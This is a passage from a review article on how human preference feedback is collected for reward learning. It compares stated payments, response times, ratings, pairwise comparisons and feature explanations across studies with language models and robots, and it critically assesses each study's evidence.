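Unlike a slider, money has no upper limit, so Whitfill and Slocum asked people the most they would pay to get the better of two replies. They hired five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, and collected over 25,000 judgements. Some annotators instead compared each improvement with a reference improvement worth 1. Because people differ in how much they tend to offer, the researchers divided each annotator's amounts by that person's standard deviation. This puts everyone on a common scale but assumes that all five cared equally strongly on average.

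The system then learns rewards by minimising the squared error between their differences and the stated amounts. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with enough data this always selects the best available model. The proof assumes that the person answers accurately and that each extra dollar is worth the same to them.

The researchers' most direct test used pairs of simplified models that differed on only three prompts, so annotators could also say which model they preferred overall. In 401 cases, training on the stated amounts favoured the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. The result supports the theory, since the annotators' amounts were accurate enough to improve the trade-offs. But the researchers had tried several designs in pilots and expanded the one that looked promising, which may exaggerate the result.

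In a larger simulation, Whitfill and Slocum replaced human answers with exact reward differences from an existing reward model. Training on these differences produced 50% more reward than training only on which option had the higher reward. After 2,000 training steps, it was also ahead of ordinary DPO after more than 14,000. They conclude that such data would be worth collecting even if developers could collect only a tenth as much of it. That doesn't follow for human answers, because the simulated answers contained no noise.

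The results with real annotations and a real language model are weaker. On held-out pairs, the model trained on stated amounts favoured the preferred reply 51.6% of the time and ordinary DPO 51.1%, both barely better than chance. The gap widened to 56.7% against 52.8% when Whitfill and Slocum gave more weight to pairs for which people would pay more, as they had hoped, since the method is supposed to concentrate on what matters most. The method did better than ordinary DPO on differences of substance (47.2% against 44.8%) and worse on differences of style (55.6% against 66.7%). On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares replies with those of GPT-4, it won 5.9% of comparisons and ordinary DPO 3.8%. The gain is 2.1 percentage points, which the researchers describe as almost 55% more wins without reporting a significance test.

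These figures also depend heavily on a setting that limits how far training can move the model. With a looser limit, the new method favoured the preferred reply 65% of the time and ordinary DPO 50%. With a tighter limit, both fell to 34%, worse than chance. The new method matched or beat ordinary DPO every time, but the size of its advantage is hard to estimate because the results vary so much.

The annotators named amounts of money but didn't pay them. Whitfill and Slocum cite experimental economics for the claim that stated and real payments usually don't differ greatly, but people rarely buy individual chatbot replies, so they have little experience pricing them. On a small shared set of examples, the annotators agreed with one another only about 67% of the time. They reported that naming an amount took only roughly 6–10% longer than making a choice.

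### Inferring strength from response times

Developers might be able to learn how strong a preference is from how long a person takes to choose, without asking. People tend to decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the options are close, and software can record the time without any extra effort from them. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard explanation from psychology in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold in favour of one. The larger the difference in reward between the options, the faster the evidence builds up. A more cautious person has a higher threshold, so she answers more slowly and makes fewer mistakes.

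If one looks only at the choices, this is exactly the Bradley–Terry model, with β equal to twice the threshold. But the model also predicts how long decisions take. With a threshold of 1, and time in arbitrary units, it gives:

| Reward gap | Chance of picking the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

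A person with a gap of 2 and a person with a gap of 4 both pick the better option almost every time, so their choices look nearly the same. But the second person decides about twice as fast. Response times therefore help most when preferences are strong, which is when choices provide the least information about their strength.

The study estimates the gap in value between two options by counting each choice as +1 or −1, averaging over repeated answers to the same question, and dividing by the average decision time. The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to participants in three existing datasets, then used it to simulate new answers. Within a fixed amount of time, the system identified the best option more reliably when it used response times as well as choices. This comparison is fairer than most because it limits time rather than the number of questions. But the simulated answers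 came from the same model that the system assumed, and preference datasets for language models rarely contain the repeated answers that the method averages.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to estimate the average preference of many anonymous people who want different things, even if each person answers only once. Suppose a quarter of them prefer reply A by 4 points and the rest prefer reply B by 1 point. The average preference is 0.25 points in favour of A. But with β = 1, only about 45% of the choices go to A, so a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled choices ranks B higher, however much data it has. Response times can correct this, because A's supporters decide in about half the time B's supporters take. The method uses each choice and its response time to estimate that person's reward gap.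 A single estimate is very noisy, but the average of the estimates approaches the true average preference as the data grow.

The researchers tested the method on nearly 14,000 decisions by 98 people, who chose between a smaller amount of money now and a larger amount later. The target was the average of the participants' preferences, which the researchers estimated from each person's own choices. With 5,000 anonymous answers, the cosine similarity to this target was about 0.998 with response times and 0.993–0.994 without. Adding response times reduced the angle between the learned and target weights from about 6.5 degrees to under 4. Real response times consistently improved the estimate, but the problem was easy, with only two features, and choices alone already came very close to the target.

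The method assumes that everyone is equally cautious. If they aren't, the system may treat a careful person's slowness as a sign of weak preference and give her too little influence on the average. Reading time is another problem, because a long reply takes longer to judge whatever the reader thinks of it. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* adds that response times may be unreliable in crowdsourcing, where people's attention varies. According to Echenique and colleagues, standard datasets for training language models don't yet record response times.

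*ResponseRank* is designed to handle some of these problems. It ranks each annotator's comparisons separately, from fastest to slowest, so it never compares a slow reader's times with a fast reader's. It then trains the reward model to predict larger reward gaps for the faster comparisons, without converting seconds into a specific gap. Developers can also group comparisons by the length of the replies. If a group contains only one comparison, the training formula becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula. In simulations, the method matched ordinary training with 61–83% of the data.

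The approach failed when the researchers tested it with real response times. In the judgements of MultiPref's 227 crowdworkers, response times were not a useful signal of preference strength. The researchers suspect this is because the workers also had to grade and explain each choice, so the recorded times covered much more than the choice itself. Response times may or may not help with a simpler questionnaire, which this test did not examine.

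The same experiment also tested annotators' own ratings of preference strength, either "slight" or "clear". Using these ratings raised the score on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, by 0.6 percentage points, which was not significant (p = 0.41). The researchers attribute this to noise in the ratings and the small number of suitable comparisons, since the method needs answers with different strength labels to build a ranking. A two-step label is also much coarser than a slider.

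The most useful signal was agreement. Four people judged each pair, and when the researchers treated more agreement as a sign of a stronger preference, the score rose by 3.0 points. The method also needed about 30% fewer pairs to match ordinary training. But it requires several people to judge every pair, and agreement is slightly different from strength of preference. Four annotators may split evenly because the replies are almost equally good, or because two of them strongly prefer one reply and two strongly prefer the other.

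## Are ratings of single items better than comparisons?

Like slider positions, ratings of single items can contain more detail than choices, but people have to use the scale consistently. In experiments, people who compared items usually made fewer errors than people who scored them, and they taught a robot a game in fewer attempts. Ratings did as well or better when people only had to call a short video clip good or bad.

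### What a common scale offers

Rating ten replies takes ten answers, and the scores give the gap for all 45 pairs. Nine comparisons are enough to link ten replies, but they may give little information about some pairs. If a person compares the first reply with the second, the second with the third, and so on, the system can estimate the gap between the first and the tenth only by adding up nine uncertain gaps. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that with such a chain and a fixed number of answers, the total squared error grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of items. If the comparisons are spread evenly over all pairs, it grows only with the square.

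A rating also shows whether an option is any good. White, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* that someone comparing two poor clips can't say that both are bad. Comparisons may therefore show that a robot is improving without showing how far it still is from what the person wants.

### Calibration and drift

The common scale is also the weak point of ratings. Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues note in *Interactive Robot Task Learning* that people can use the scale differently, the first items they see can anchor their later scores, and their standards can drift over time.

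Suppose a person rates replies from 0 to 10. By her standards at ten o'clock, reply A deserves a 6 and reply B a 6.5. She gives A a 6 at ten, then reads many good replies and becomes one point stricter, so when she reaches B at eleven she gives it a 5.5. A now scores half a point higher, although she would have preferred B at either time. If she had compared the two at eleven, she would have judged both a point lower and still picked B.

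The same drift reverses the order of any pair in which the better reply leads by less than one point and she rates it later. If she rates the better reply first, the drift exaggerates its lead.

Differences between raters are easier to correct than drift. If one rater gives everything 2 points more than another, a developer can subtract each rater's average, provided that both saw replies of similar quality. Subtracting a moving average doesn't work as well for drift, because the items themselves may be getting better or worse. A robot's later attempts should be better than its first ones, so a consistent rater's average should rise. If she becomes stricter as fast as the robot improves, her average stays flat, just as it would if her standards were constant and the robot had stopped learning.

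Interfaces can give people reference points for their ratings. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), the screen showed each new attempt by a simulated robot beside four earlier ones with their scores. The system predicted that two of these would score about the same as the new attempt, and the other two contained the most similar movements. People could revise the old scores or skip an attempt that was hard to judge. About 300 scores were enough to teach the robot to press a button. But only a handful of people took part, and the researchers compared them with a simulated teacher and with training on the true reward, so the trial doesn't show how much the reference attempts helped. The reference attempts also make a rating partly a comparison, since the person can place the new attempt between two old ones.

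### How much noise each format can tolerate

A noisy score may provide more information than an accurate choice between two items, because it contains more detail. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) shows how to weigh that extra detail against the noise.

In their model, people give n answers about d items. A score is the item's true quality plus a random error with standard deviation s. In a comparison, a random error with standard deviation c shifts the gap between the two items, and the person picks whichever then seems better. This is the Thurstone model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry that uses a normal distribution. If the answers are spread evenly and there are enough of them, the average squared error per item, in the worst case and with the best method of estimation, is

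scores: s² · d / n

comparisons: k · c² · d / n

Here k is the price of reducing a gap to a choice. Both errors shrink at the same rate as people give more answers, and both grow at the same rate with the number of items. So n and d cancel, and comparisons win if

k · c² < s²

while scores win if k · c² is larger than s². In plain words, comparisons win when people make so much less noise in comparing than in scoring that it makes up for the lost detail. Collecting more answers doesn't change which format is better.

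Shah and colleagues could place k only between two limits that are very far apart. The upper limit is never below 80 and the lower one is never above 0.0002. Comparisons are therefore certain to be better only if s is at least about nine times c, and scores only if s is less than about a seventieth of c. Most real tasks probably fall in between, where the theorem doesn't determine which is better. The 2015 paper leaves the exact boundary to future work.

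The boundary is easier to find when there are many items of nearly equal quality and many answers. The same model then gives a k of about 0.79, so comparisons are better if c is less than about 1.13 times s. If a person compares two items by scoring both in her head and subtracting, her comparison contains the errors of both scores. That makes c about 1.41 times s, so the system would learn more if she reported the scores themselves. In this case, comparisons are better only if people compare items more accurately than they would by subtracting scores.

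Scores become more informative relative to choices as the gap between two items widens. When the gap is twice c, a choice contains only about a fifth as much information about the size of the gap as it does when the items are nearly equal.

### Errors and times among crowdworkers

To test whether people compare items more accurately than they score them, Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In each, they randomly assigned 100 workers to either score or compare items. In the age task, for example, one group estimated the ages of people in photographs, while the other saw the photographs in pairs and picked the older person. The researchers converted the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted a tie as half an error.

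The results below come from the 2015 paper, which gives different figures for several tasks. The largest change is in the distance task, where the error for scores fell from 46% to 20%.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
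| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of product taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was more accurate than rating in six of the seven tasks, with the widest margins for circles and piano notes, which people judge by sight or hearing. This advantage is hard to explain if people compare two items by scoring each and subtracting. The tagline and search result tasks are closest to preference learning. They had no correct answer, so "error" means how often workers disagreed with one another. Each format had the lower error on one of these two tasks, by only a few points.

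The times are for a whole task. The comparison group saw the questions in pairs, so its members may have given fewer answers, and the time per answer may have differed much less than the total time.

Shah and colleagues also estimated the true values from the answers of five randomly chosen workers at a time, using the original scores. They repeated this 100 times for each of three tasks. Comparisons gave a lower squared error for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). For spelling, where the two groups' error rates were close, the squared errors were nearly the same (0.358 for comparisons and 0.350 for scores). Comparisons also recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks. The rank correlation with the true order is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random order. For distances, it was 0.547 with comparisons and 0.085 with scores.

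That last figure is surprising, since individual workers' scores put 80% of the distance pairs in the right order. A few wild guesses may have distorted the averages of five. If so, workers could tell which distance was longer but didn't share a sense of how long a mile is. A comparison limits the damage, because a wildly wrong answer counts no more than a slightly wrong one.

Shah and colleagues advise developers to collect a few ratings and a few comparisons of items whose true values are known, measure the noise in each, and then choose a format. This works for quantities such as ages and distances, but not for preferences, which have no known true values.

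### Teaching a robot with stars or choices

In the crowdworker experiments, no system learned from the answers while people were giving them. Hindemith and colleagues tested feedback to a robot that did learn during the session. At Bielefeld University, 30 people taught a humanoid robot called Pepper to swing a ball on a string into a cup, all starting from the same demonstration, which narrowly failed. One group rated each attempt from one to five stars, while the other watched two attempts and picked the better one. A session ended when the robot succeeded five times in a row or after 80 attempts.

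The robot learned in fewer attempts from choices than from stars. It first hit the cup after 18.9 attempts on average in the choice group, compared with 36 in the star group (p < 0.01), and 30% of its attempts succeeded, compared with 18% (p < 0.05). Eight people in the star group never got five hits in a row, compared with three in the choice group. Participants didn't seem to notice the difference, as their questionnaire answers on satisfaction, workload, ease of use and the robot's competence did not differ significantly between groups. Total teaching time didn't differ significantly either, at 432 seconds with choices and 389 with stars.

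The two groups also used different learning algorithms. With stars, the robot made ten attempts and then shifted its movement towards the highest-rated ones. With choices, it tried two opposite variations and immediately adopted the one the person preferred. In 80 attempts, it could therefore update its movement 40 times with choices but only eight times with stars. The algorithm for choices might simply have been better.

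Hindemith and colleagues tested this by replacing the people with two cameras that measured how far the ball was from the cup. They ran each algorithm 30 times. The star algorithm received the exact distances, while the other received only comparisons showing which of two attempts came closer.

| Who judged the attempts | Format | First hit, average attempt | Share of attempts that hit |
|---|---|---|---|
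| People | Stars | 36.0 | 18% |
| People | Choices | 18.9 | 30% |
| Cameras | Exact distances | 24.1 | 25% |
| Cameras | Closer of two | 27.9 | 19% |

When cameras gave the feedback instead of people, the star algorithm had the higher share of hits (p < 0.05), and the difference in first hits was not significant. The advantage of choices therefore seems to come from how people judge, not from the algorithm. It is less clear why the stars caused trouble. The cameras gave exact distances, while people had only five steps, so some of the loss may come from the coarse scale and some from inconsistent use of it. Rounding the cameras' distances to five steps would have separated these two effects.

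Interviews suggest that drift was at least part of the problem. Several people in the star group said they first gave high ratings when the ball came close to the rim, but gave five stars only for hits after they saw the first one. Hindemith and colleagues report ten such people in one place and six in another. Nobody in the choice group reported changing strategy, but they reported errors about as often as the star group, mostly because two attempts looked too similar or were hard to judge.

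### When ratings are quicker

White and colleagues got results more favourable to ratings. They asked 20 people to train simulated robots by judging video clips one to two seconds long. Seven people taught a cheetah-like robot to run, seven taught another robot to swim, and six taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and another 30 minutes choosing between two clips, in random order. Because the time was fixed, people could give more judgements in the quicker format.

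People gave about 14 ratings a minute but 8.7 choices. With the running robot, a choice took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the two clips often looked very similar. But each choice covers two clips, so people judged more clips per minute when comparing, about 17 against 14.

In running and swimming, the robots learned about as well from ratings as from choices, or better. Both formats produced a backflip, and White and colleagues thought the one from ratings looked more like what they wanted. They report no significance tests, and the running results were uneven. One participant's ratings led to a very poor final reward. Ratings had a clearer lead among the three best participants, but that comparison is much weaker evidence because it selects people by their results. Ratings also did better when one of the researchers gave the feedback, though in only one run for each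 robot and format.

Participants were evenly split on which format they liked more, but they said in questionnaires that choosing was more demanding and discouraging than rating, and they felt they had done the task better with ratings. In the cup-and-ball study, workload was about the same for both formats. One likely reason for the difference is that White and colleagues' participants tried both formats and could compare them, while Hindemith and colleagues' participants tried only one.

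To learn from the ratings, the system needs an estimate of where a person draws the line between bad and good. White and colleagues set that line so that the reward model puts the same share of clips in each category as the person did. If she calls 70% of the clips bad, the 70% with the lowest predicted rewards count as bad. The line adjusts to strict or lenient raters without raters having to describe their standards. But the same line applies to the whole set, so it can't correct for a person who becomes stricter halfway through. White and colleagues name inconsistency and fatigue as open problems.

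White and colleagues also varied the number of categories. One of the researchers trained the running robot three times with each number from two to eight, and three to seven categories worked better than two or eight. More categories let a rating distinguish more levels of quality, but they also make it harder for a person to say what separates a 5 from a 6. Simulated raters, who have no such difficulty, gave mixed results. In one walking task, ratings with five or six categories beat binary choices. For a four-legged robot, ratings with two or three categories beat them, and adding more made learning worse. White and colleagues suspect that the cause was the evenly spaced boundaries they gave the simulated raters.

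In *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) compared fine and coarse ratings using two groups of crowdworkers who judged a robot's behaviour. The binary answers were ratings of one item at a time, not choices between two. People who gave numerical scores were less consistent when they labelled the same data again, but the researchers still conclude that these scores help a robot learn if the system handles them properly. The two findings are compatible because someone who changes a 7 to an 8 is inconsistent on a ten-point scale but would have given a thumbs up both times.

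### Close calls at the top

Coarse ratings work poorly when a developer needs to know which of two good options is better. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) studies this in a model without noise. Everyone agrees on the order of the items, but each person has an unknown threshold and gives a thumbs up to everything above it. If two items have qualities of 0.50 and 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, only someone whose threshold lies between them will rate them differently. If thresholds are spread evenly over the scale, that is one person in 100.

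Villemaud and colleagues prove that the number of raters needed for a nearly perfect ranking grows with the square of the number of items. The number of comparisons needed grows only slightly faster than the number of items. For 100 items, ignoring constant factors, that is about 10,000 raters against fewer than 700 comparisons. Differences between raters are useful in this model because if everyone had the same threshold, they would all divide the items into the same two groups, and more ratings would add nothing. The model fits a website that ranks a fixed list better than it fits a system that learns feature weights, because such a system can apply what it learns from one item to another.

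Developers can also use both formats. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) treats a rating as a comparison with an invisible reference item, whose quality the system also learns. In simulations where a rating and a comparison cost the same, ratings, comparisons and an even mixture all worked about equally well, with comparisons slightly ahead.

Using both formats worked better than either alone when a comparison used three or eight times as much of the budget as a rating, a few items were far better than the rest, and accuracy counted most for those top items. The system first used ratings to find promising items and then asked for comparisons mainly among them. In the most favourable simulation, the weighted correlation with the true scores rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9 with both. The division of the budget hardly mattered, as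 long as each format got at least a tenth. Ratings quickly separated good items from bad ones, but the best items all beat the reference easily, so only comparisons could put them in order.

That simulation had a budget equal to 1,000 ratings per item, and the gains were smaller with smaller budgets. It also assumed that one person can give many independent ratings of the same item, which Fageot and colleagues call unrealistic. No people took part, so the idea still needs a test that uses people's answers and measures the effort of giving them. White and colleagues suggest a similar order for robots, with ratings first to get a broad picture and choices afterwards to refine it.

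Most earlier studies favour comparisons, according to Fageot and colleagues, who know of only one paper that argues the opposite. The human studies here suggest that ratings do as well or better when two broad categories are enough and people spend much of their time telling similar clips apart. Comparisons did better when people had to put a number on something they could more easily judge side by side, and when the robot's progress changed what counted as a good attempt.

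## Does it help to say which features mattered?

Choices, sliders and ratings all record judgments of whole options. The system has to infer from many of these judgments which features a person cares about, even though the person may be able to name them. In the two main studies that asked people which features mattered, systems learned more from the same number of comparisons, and in one study people usually preferred the resulting behaviour. But both studies used short lists of well-defined features. If the list is incomplete, or if people forget to mention something that matters to them, their answers about features can mislead the system.

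### Naming the feature that decided a choice

To learn from a relevance checkbox, Basu and colleagues define each feature's contribution to the reward gap as its weight multiplied by the difference between the two options on that feature. In their model, someone who makes no mistakes names the feature with the largest contribution.

Suppose a person's weights for accuracy and brevity add up to 1 and neither is negative. Reply P is 1 point better than reply Q on accuracy and 3 points better on brevity. Everyone prefers P, so the choice teaches the system nothing about w₁, the weight for accuracy. But if she says that accuracy decided it, then

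1 · w₁ > 3 · w₂ = 3 · (1 − w₁)

and w₁ must be above 0.75. P's lead in brevity was three times its lead in accuracy, so accuracy could only have mattered more if she cares about it more than three times as much. The opposite answer would be less useful, because it only rules out values above 0.75.

People make mistakes here too, so Basu and colleagues turn the contributions into probabilities:

P(she names accuracy) = e^(β · w₁) / (e^(β · w₁) + e^(β · 3 · w₂))

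With a β of 2.5, the value they used in most simulations, she names accuracy 82% of the time if w₁ is 0.9, 62% if it is 0.8 and 8% if it is 0.5. The answer "accuracy" therefore makes a high w₁ much more likely but doesn't rule out a lower one. Each answer reveals more when there are more features. In Basu and colleagues' driving task, which has seven features, an error-free answer gives six inequalities, one for each feature she did not name.

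The learner treats the choice and the feature as separate pieces of evidence, and the formula uses only the size of the difference between the options. A person who picks the wrong trajectory by mistake can therefore still usefully report that speed was the main difference. But the formula as printed works only for features with positive weights. Under this formula, someone who dislikes speed and picks the slower car for that reason would be unlikely to name speed. The formula that Basu and colleagues use to estimate noise avoids this problem by taking the absolute value of the whole contribution.

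### Results for driving style

Basu and colleagues first simulated users with 20 different sets of weights, each answering up to 40 questions. The system chose each question from a pool of 7,000, looking for the one whose answer should rule out the most candidate weights. When the simulated users made no errors, adding the feature question significantly improved all four measures of learning. The evidence was strongest for the probability that the system gave to the true weights (p < 0.0001) and weakest for weight similarity (p = 0.02).

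To make the simulated users more realistic, the researchers ran a pilot with a few real people and estimated how consistently they answered. For comparisons, β was 1.6 when people only compared trajectories and 5.65 when they also named a feature. With a reward gap of 1, a β of 1.6 means picking the better option 83% of the time, and a β of 5.65 means picking it 99.6% of the time. The participants also felt that the feature questions helped them compare, rating this 6.0 out of 7 on average.

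The feature question may not be the only reason people chose more consistently. When the system could ask for a feature, it preferred pairs that differed in only a few respects, because the answer would then be more useful. Such pairs are also easier to compare. Basu and colleagues acknowledge this, but they didn't show people the same pairs with and without the feature question, which would have separated the two effects. They also built the higher consistency into their noisy simulations. Feature questions again did better on every measure, but partly because the simulated users who answered them made fewer mistakes in their choices.

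Another simulation tested the feature answers more directly. Its users always chose correctly but named features with varying reliability, while the learner kept assuming a β of 2.5. As the answers went from error-free to careless, their benefit over comparisons alone shrank and then disappeared, but the system did not become much worse than if it had never asked for them.

Feature questions are hardest to answer when several features contribute about equally. Basu and colleagues let simulated users say "I don't know" when the model gave all seven features a similar probability, between about 8% and 21%. After an "I don't know", the learner used only the user's choice. In a test with one set of true weights, repeated 100 times, this raised the probability given to weights close to the true ones from 0.6 to 0.8 after 40 questions.

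When Basu and colleagues built the skipping rule into question selection, to avoid questions that people were likely to skip, the figure fell to 0.23, about as poor as with no feature questions at all. They suspect that the rule interacts badly with a selection method that considers only how many candidate weights an answer would eliminate. At least with this method, it is better to offer "I don't know" but leave the skipping rule out of question selection.

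In the main study, ten students answered 20 questions of each type and could skip the feature part. The system learned one driving style from each set of answers. The students then compared the two styles in ten new traffic situations and picked the one learned with feature questions 74% of the time. They also rated it significantly higher on how well it matched what they wanted and what they expected, whether they would like to ride in the car, and how well it balanced safety and efficiency.

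This is stronger support than Wilde and colleagues' drinks task provided for sliders, where people were not measurably happier with what the robot had learned. Testing ten traffic situations may have made a difference easier to detect than asking about a single favourite trajectory. Still, the result rests on about 100 choices by ten people. Both methods used 20 comparisons, but the feature condition also collected up to 20 additional answers, so the study doesn't show whether another 20 comparisons would have helped as much.

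### Comparing features one by one

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask about every feature. In their main task, people choose which of two mushrooms is better to eat, and also which has the better colour, the better smell and so on. The system trains on all of these answers together:

total loss = (1 − m) · loss on the choice + m · sum of the losses on the features

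Each loss is the Bradley–Terry penalty for one answer, and m sets how much the feature answers count. A value of 0.5 worked best.

Suppose the system scores mushroom A 1 point above mushroom B on colour and 1 point below on smell, so the two mushrooms tie. A person prefers A overall and on both colour and smell. The penalty is 0.69 for the overall choice, 0.31 for colour and 1.31 for smell, so the total loss is 0.5 · 0.69 + 0.5 · (0.31 + 1.31) = 1.16. Smell has the largest penalty, so training mainly corrects the smell score. The overall choice alone would indicate only that A's total should be higher.

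Her answers about features show which colour she prefers, but not how much colour matters to her compared with smell. The system still needs her overall choices to learn that, unless she also describes what decided them.

### Turning silence into training data

Peng and colleagues also use the features people don't mention. After making a choice, a person describes in her own words which features were important. The system treats the others as irrelevant, so she should make the same choice if the two options swapped their values on those features. It swaps the values and adds the result to the training data as a new pair.

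In the earlier example, suppose P and Q have the following scores out of 10, and she mentions only accuracy:

| Reply | Accuracy | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| P, which she preferred | 7 | 8 |
| Q | 6 | 5 |
| P after the swap, still labelled as preferred | 7 | 5 |
| Q after the swap | 6 | 8 |

The system learned nothing from the original pair, because P was better on both features. In the new pair, P is 1 point better on accuracy and 3 points worse on brevity. If she would still choose P, w₁ is above 0.75, which is what Basu and colleagues' question would have revealed. With the swap, any system that learns from choices can use the reason, without a separate formula for feature answers.

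Swapping features can also produce many pairs from one answer. If the options have six features and she mentions one, the system can swap any combination of the other five, which gives up to 31 new pairs.

With three or more features, however, swapping assumes more than the relevance checkbox does. Suppose accuracy contributes 5 points to P's lead, brevity 3 and politeness 3. If asked which feature was *most* responsible, she would correctly choose accuracy. But if the system then swaps brevity and politeness between P and Q, P is 5 points ahead on accuracy and 6 behind on the rest. She would now prefer Q, so the new pair has the wrong label. Peng and colleagues avoid this by asking for all the important features, so she should mention all three. Swapping is not safe with a checkbox that allows only one answer.

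### Mushrooms and flights

In their first experiment, Peng and colleagues simulated people who answered without errors. Each mushroom had six features with three possible values, and the researchers varied whether one, three or all six features mattered. They compared choices alone with choices plus feature comparisons, choices plus descriptions, and all three together. Choices alone did worst, adding either comparisons or descriptions helped, and the full combination needed the fewest examples to learn an accurate reward function. The advantage was largest when only a few features mattered, which makes sense because the system can then exchange more of the features that don't matter.

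The second experiment used descriptions that people had written for an earlier study of flight booking. Each flight had eight features, such as price, airline and number of stops. The descriptions were often informal, and GPT-4 converted each one into a list of relevant features. Across 20 reward functions, the full combination again learned faster than choices alone. The choices and feature comparisons were still simulated, so the experiment tests only whether ordinary writing is clear enough for the method.

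Then 36 online workers judged mushrooms themselves. Twelve only made choices, twelve also compared features, and twelve did both and also described what mattered. Each worker answered 30 questions, five for each of six reward functions. Combining all three kinds of feedback again gave the most accurate reward model, especially when few features mattered. Peng and colleagues plot accuracy as curves and give no figures for the gain, so it is hard to compare with the results for sliders or ratings.

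They do give test results for effort, comparing each group with the one that made only choices:

| | Choices and feature comparisons | Choices, feature comparisons and descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Harder to describe preferences? | Yes (p = 0.02) | No significant difference (p = 0.43) |
| More frustrating? | Yes (p = 0.01) | No significant difference (p = 0.19) |
| Took longer? | Yes (p = 0.03) | No significant difference (p = 0.41) |

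Peng and colleagues conclude that descriptions let people teach more naturally without adding significantly to their effort. The claim about effort is hard to believe, because the third group had to do everything the second group did and also write a description. With twelve people per group, a few fast or patient workers could account for the pattern, so the result doesn't show that descriptions take no extra effort.

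The workers were also applying assigned reward functions, and they could check the screen to see which features mattered. The people who wrote the flight descriptions worked from assigned reward functions too, so neither experiment shows whether people can name the features behind their own preferences.

### What goes wrong when the assumptions fail

**People have to be able to name the features.** Basu and colleagues point out that this was possible for driving but won't always be, since neural networks often learn features that are hard to explain. Peng and colleagues add that a system may misunderstand which feature a description refers to. If someone calls a reply "cold" and the system takes that to mean "too brief", it will learn the wrong thing even though the person answered honestly.

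Swapping features is even harder with text. A program can swap two numbers in a table of mushrooms, but to swap the toxicity of two replies, it would have to rewrite them without changing anything else. This is one reason to ask for separate scores on each quality instead, as some language model developers do.

Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) compared written preferences with choices in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*. They had 12 people describe the kinds of app screens they like and then make eight comparisons. For each new request, a language model generated 16 candidate screens. One program picked the best candidate using the person's description, and another used their comparisons. Across all match-ups, picks based on comparisons won 60% of the time and picks based on descriptions won 51%.

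Most of the second program's lead may come from the 12,000 judgements it also used from 20 earlier participants, rather than from an advantage of choices over words. In a separate test, the program predicted 61% of a new person's choices correctly before she had answered anything, and eight comparisons added less than one percentage point. The descriptions were also general statements that people wrote before seeing any screens. It may be much easier to say why one screen is better than another when both are in view.

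**The list has to be complete.** Suppose a person prefers P because it is friendlier, but the checkboxes offer only accuracy and brevity. If she ticks accuracy because it seems closest, the system infers that w₁ is above 0.75. Her choice alone would have given no information about w₁, so the extra question has made the system worse. The system can't detect the problem from this answer, because someone who cares about accuracy would have ticked the same box. Adding "something else" or "I don't know" to the list would help if people use them.

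**The features have to contribute independently.** In a weighted sum, the weight of one feature doesn't depend on the values of the others. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails when people like an object as a whole. Someone may prefer footballs to basketballs without any opinion about bounciness or colour. How much people value one feature can also depend on another. A reader may like short replies when they are correct but prefer long ones when they are wrong, because the explanation helps her notice the error. If she names brevity when comparing two correct replies, the system will also reward brevity in wrong ones.

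In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each with nine attributes. A model that weighs all the attributes and adds them up best explained the choices of only 40% of participants. The others seemed to use shortcuts, such as looking at a single attribute.

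Such shortcuts don't hurt when a person looks at only one feature and says so, because every swap of the other features is then correct. About half of the participants in the studies of homes used a single feature, which fits Peng and colleagues' view that people usually care about only a few. With films, only 15% did.

**The method assumes that features people don't mention are irrelevant to them.** But people may also leave out a feature because it was the same in both options. If two replies are equally accurate, a reader will explain her choice by their length, even though she would never accept a short reply that was wrong. Peng and colleagues protect against this by exchanging only the values that appear in the pair. Since both replies have the same accuracy, the exchange changes nothing. They also considered giving the unmentioned features any possible value, which in this example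 would teach the system that she prefers a short, false reply to a longer, correct one.

In the screen study, people's reasons changed with the screens they were comparing. For example, they were more likely to mention font readability for a reading app. A person who doesn't mention readability when comparing two camera screens may still care about it.

People also forget some of what matters to them. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked people to list their objectives for important personal decisions. In three studies, participants left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as relevant, and they considered the missing ones almost as important as those they had listed. The same happened in a case study at a technology company.

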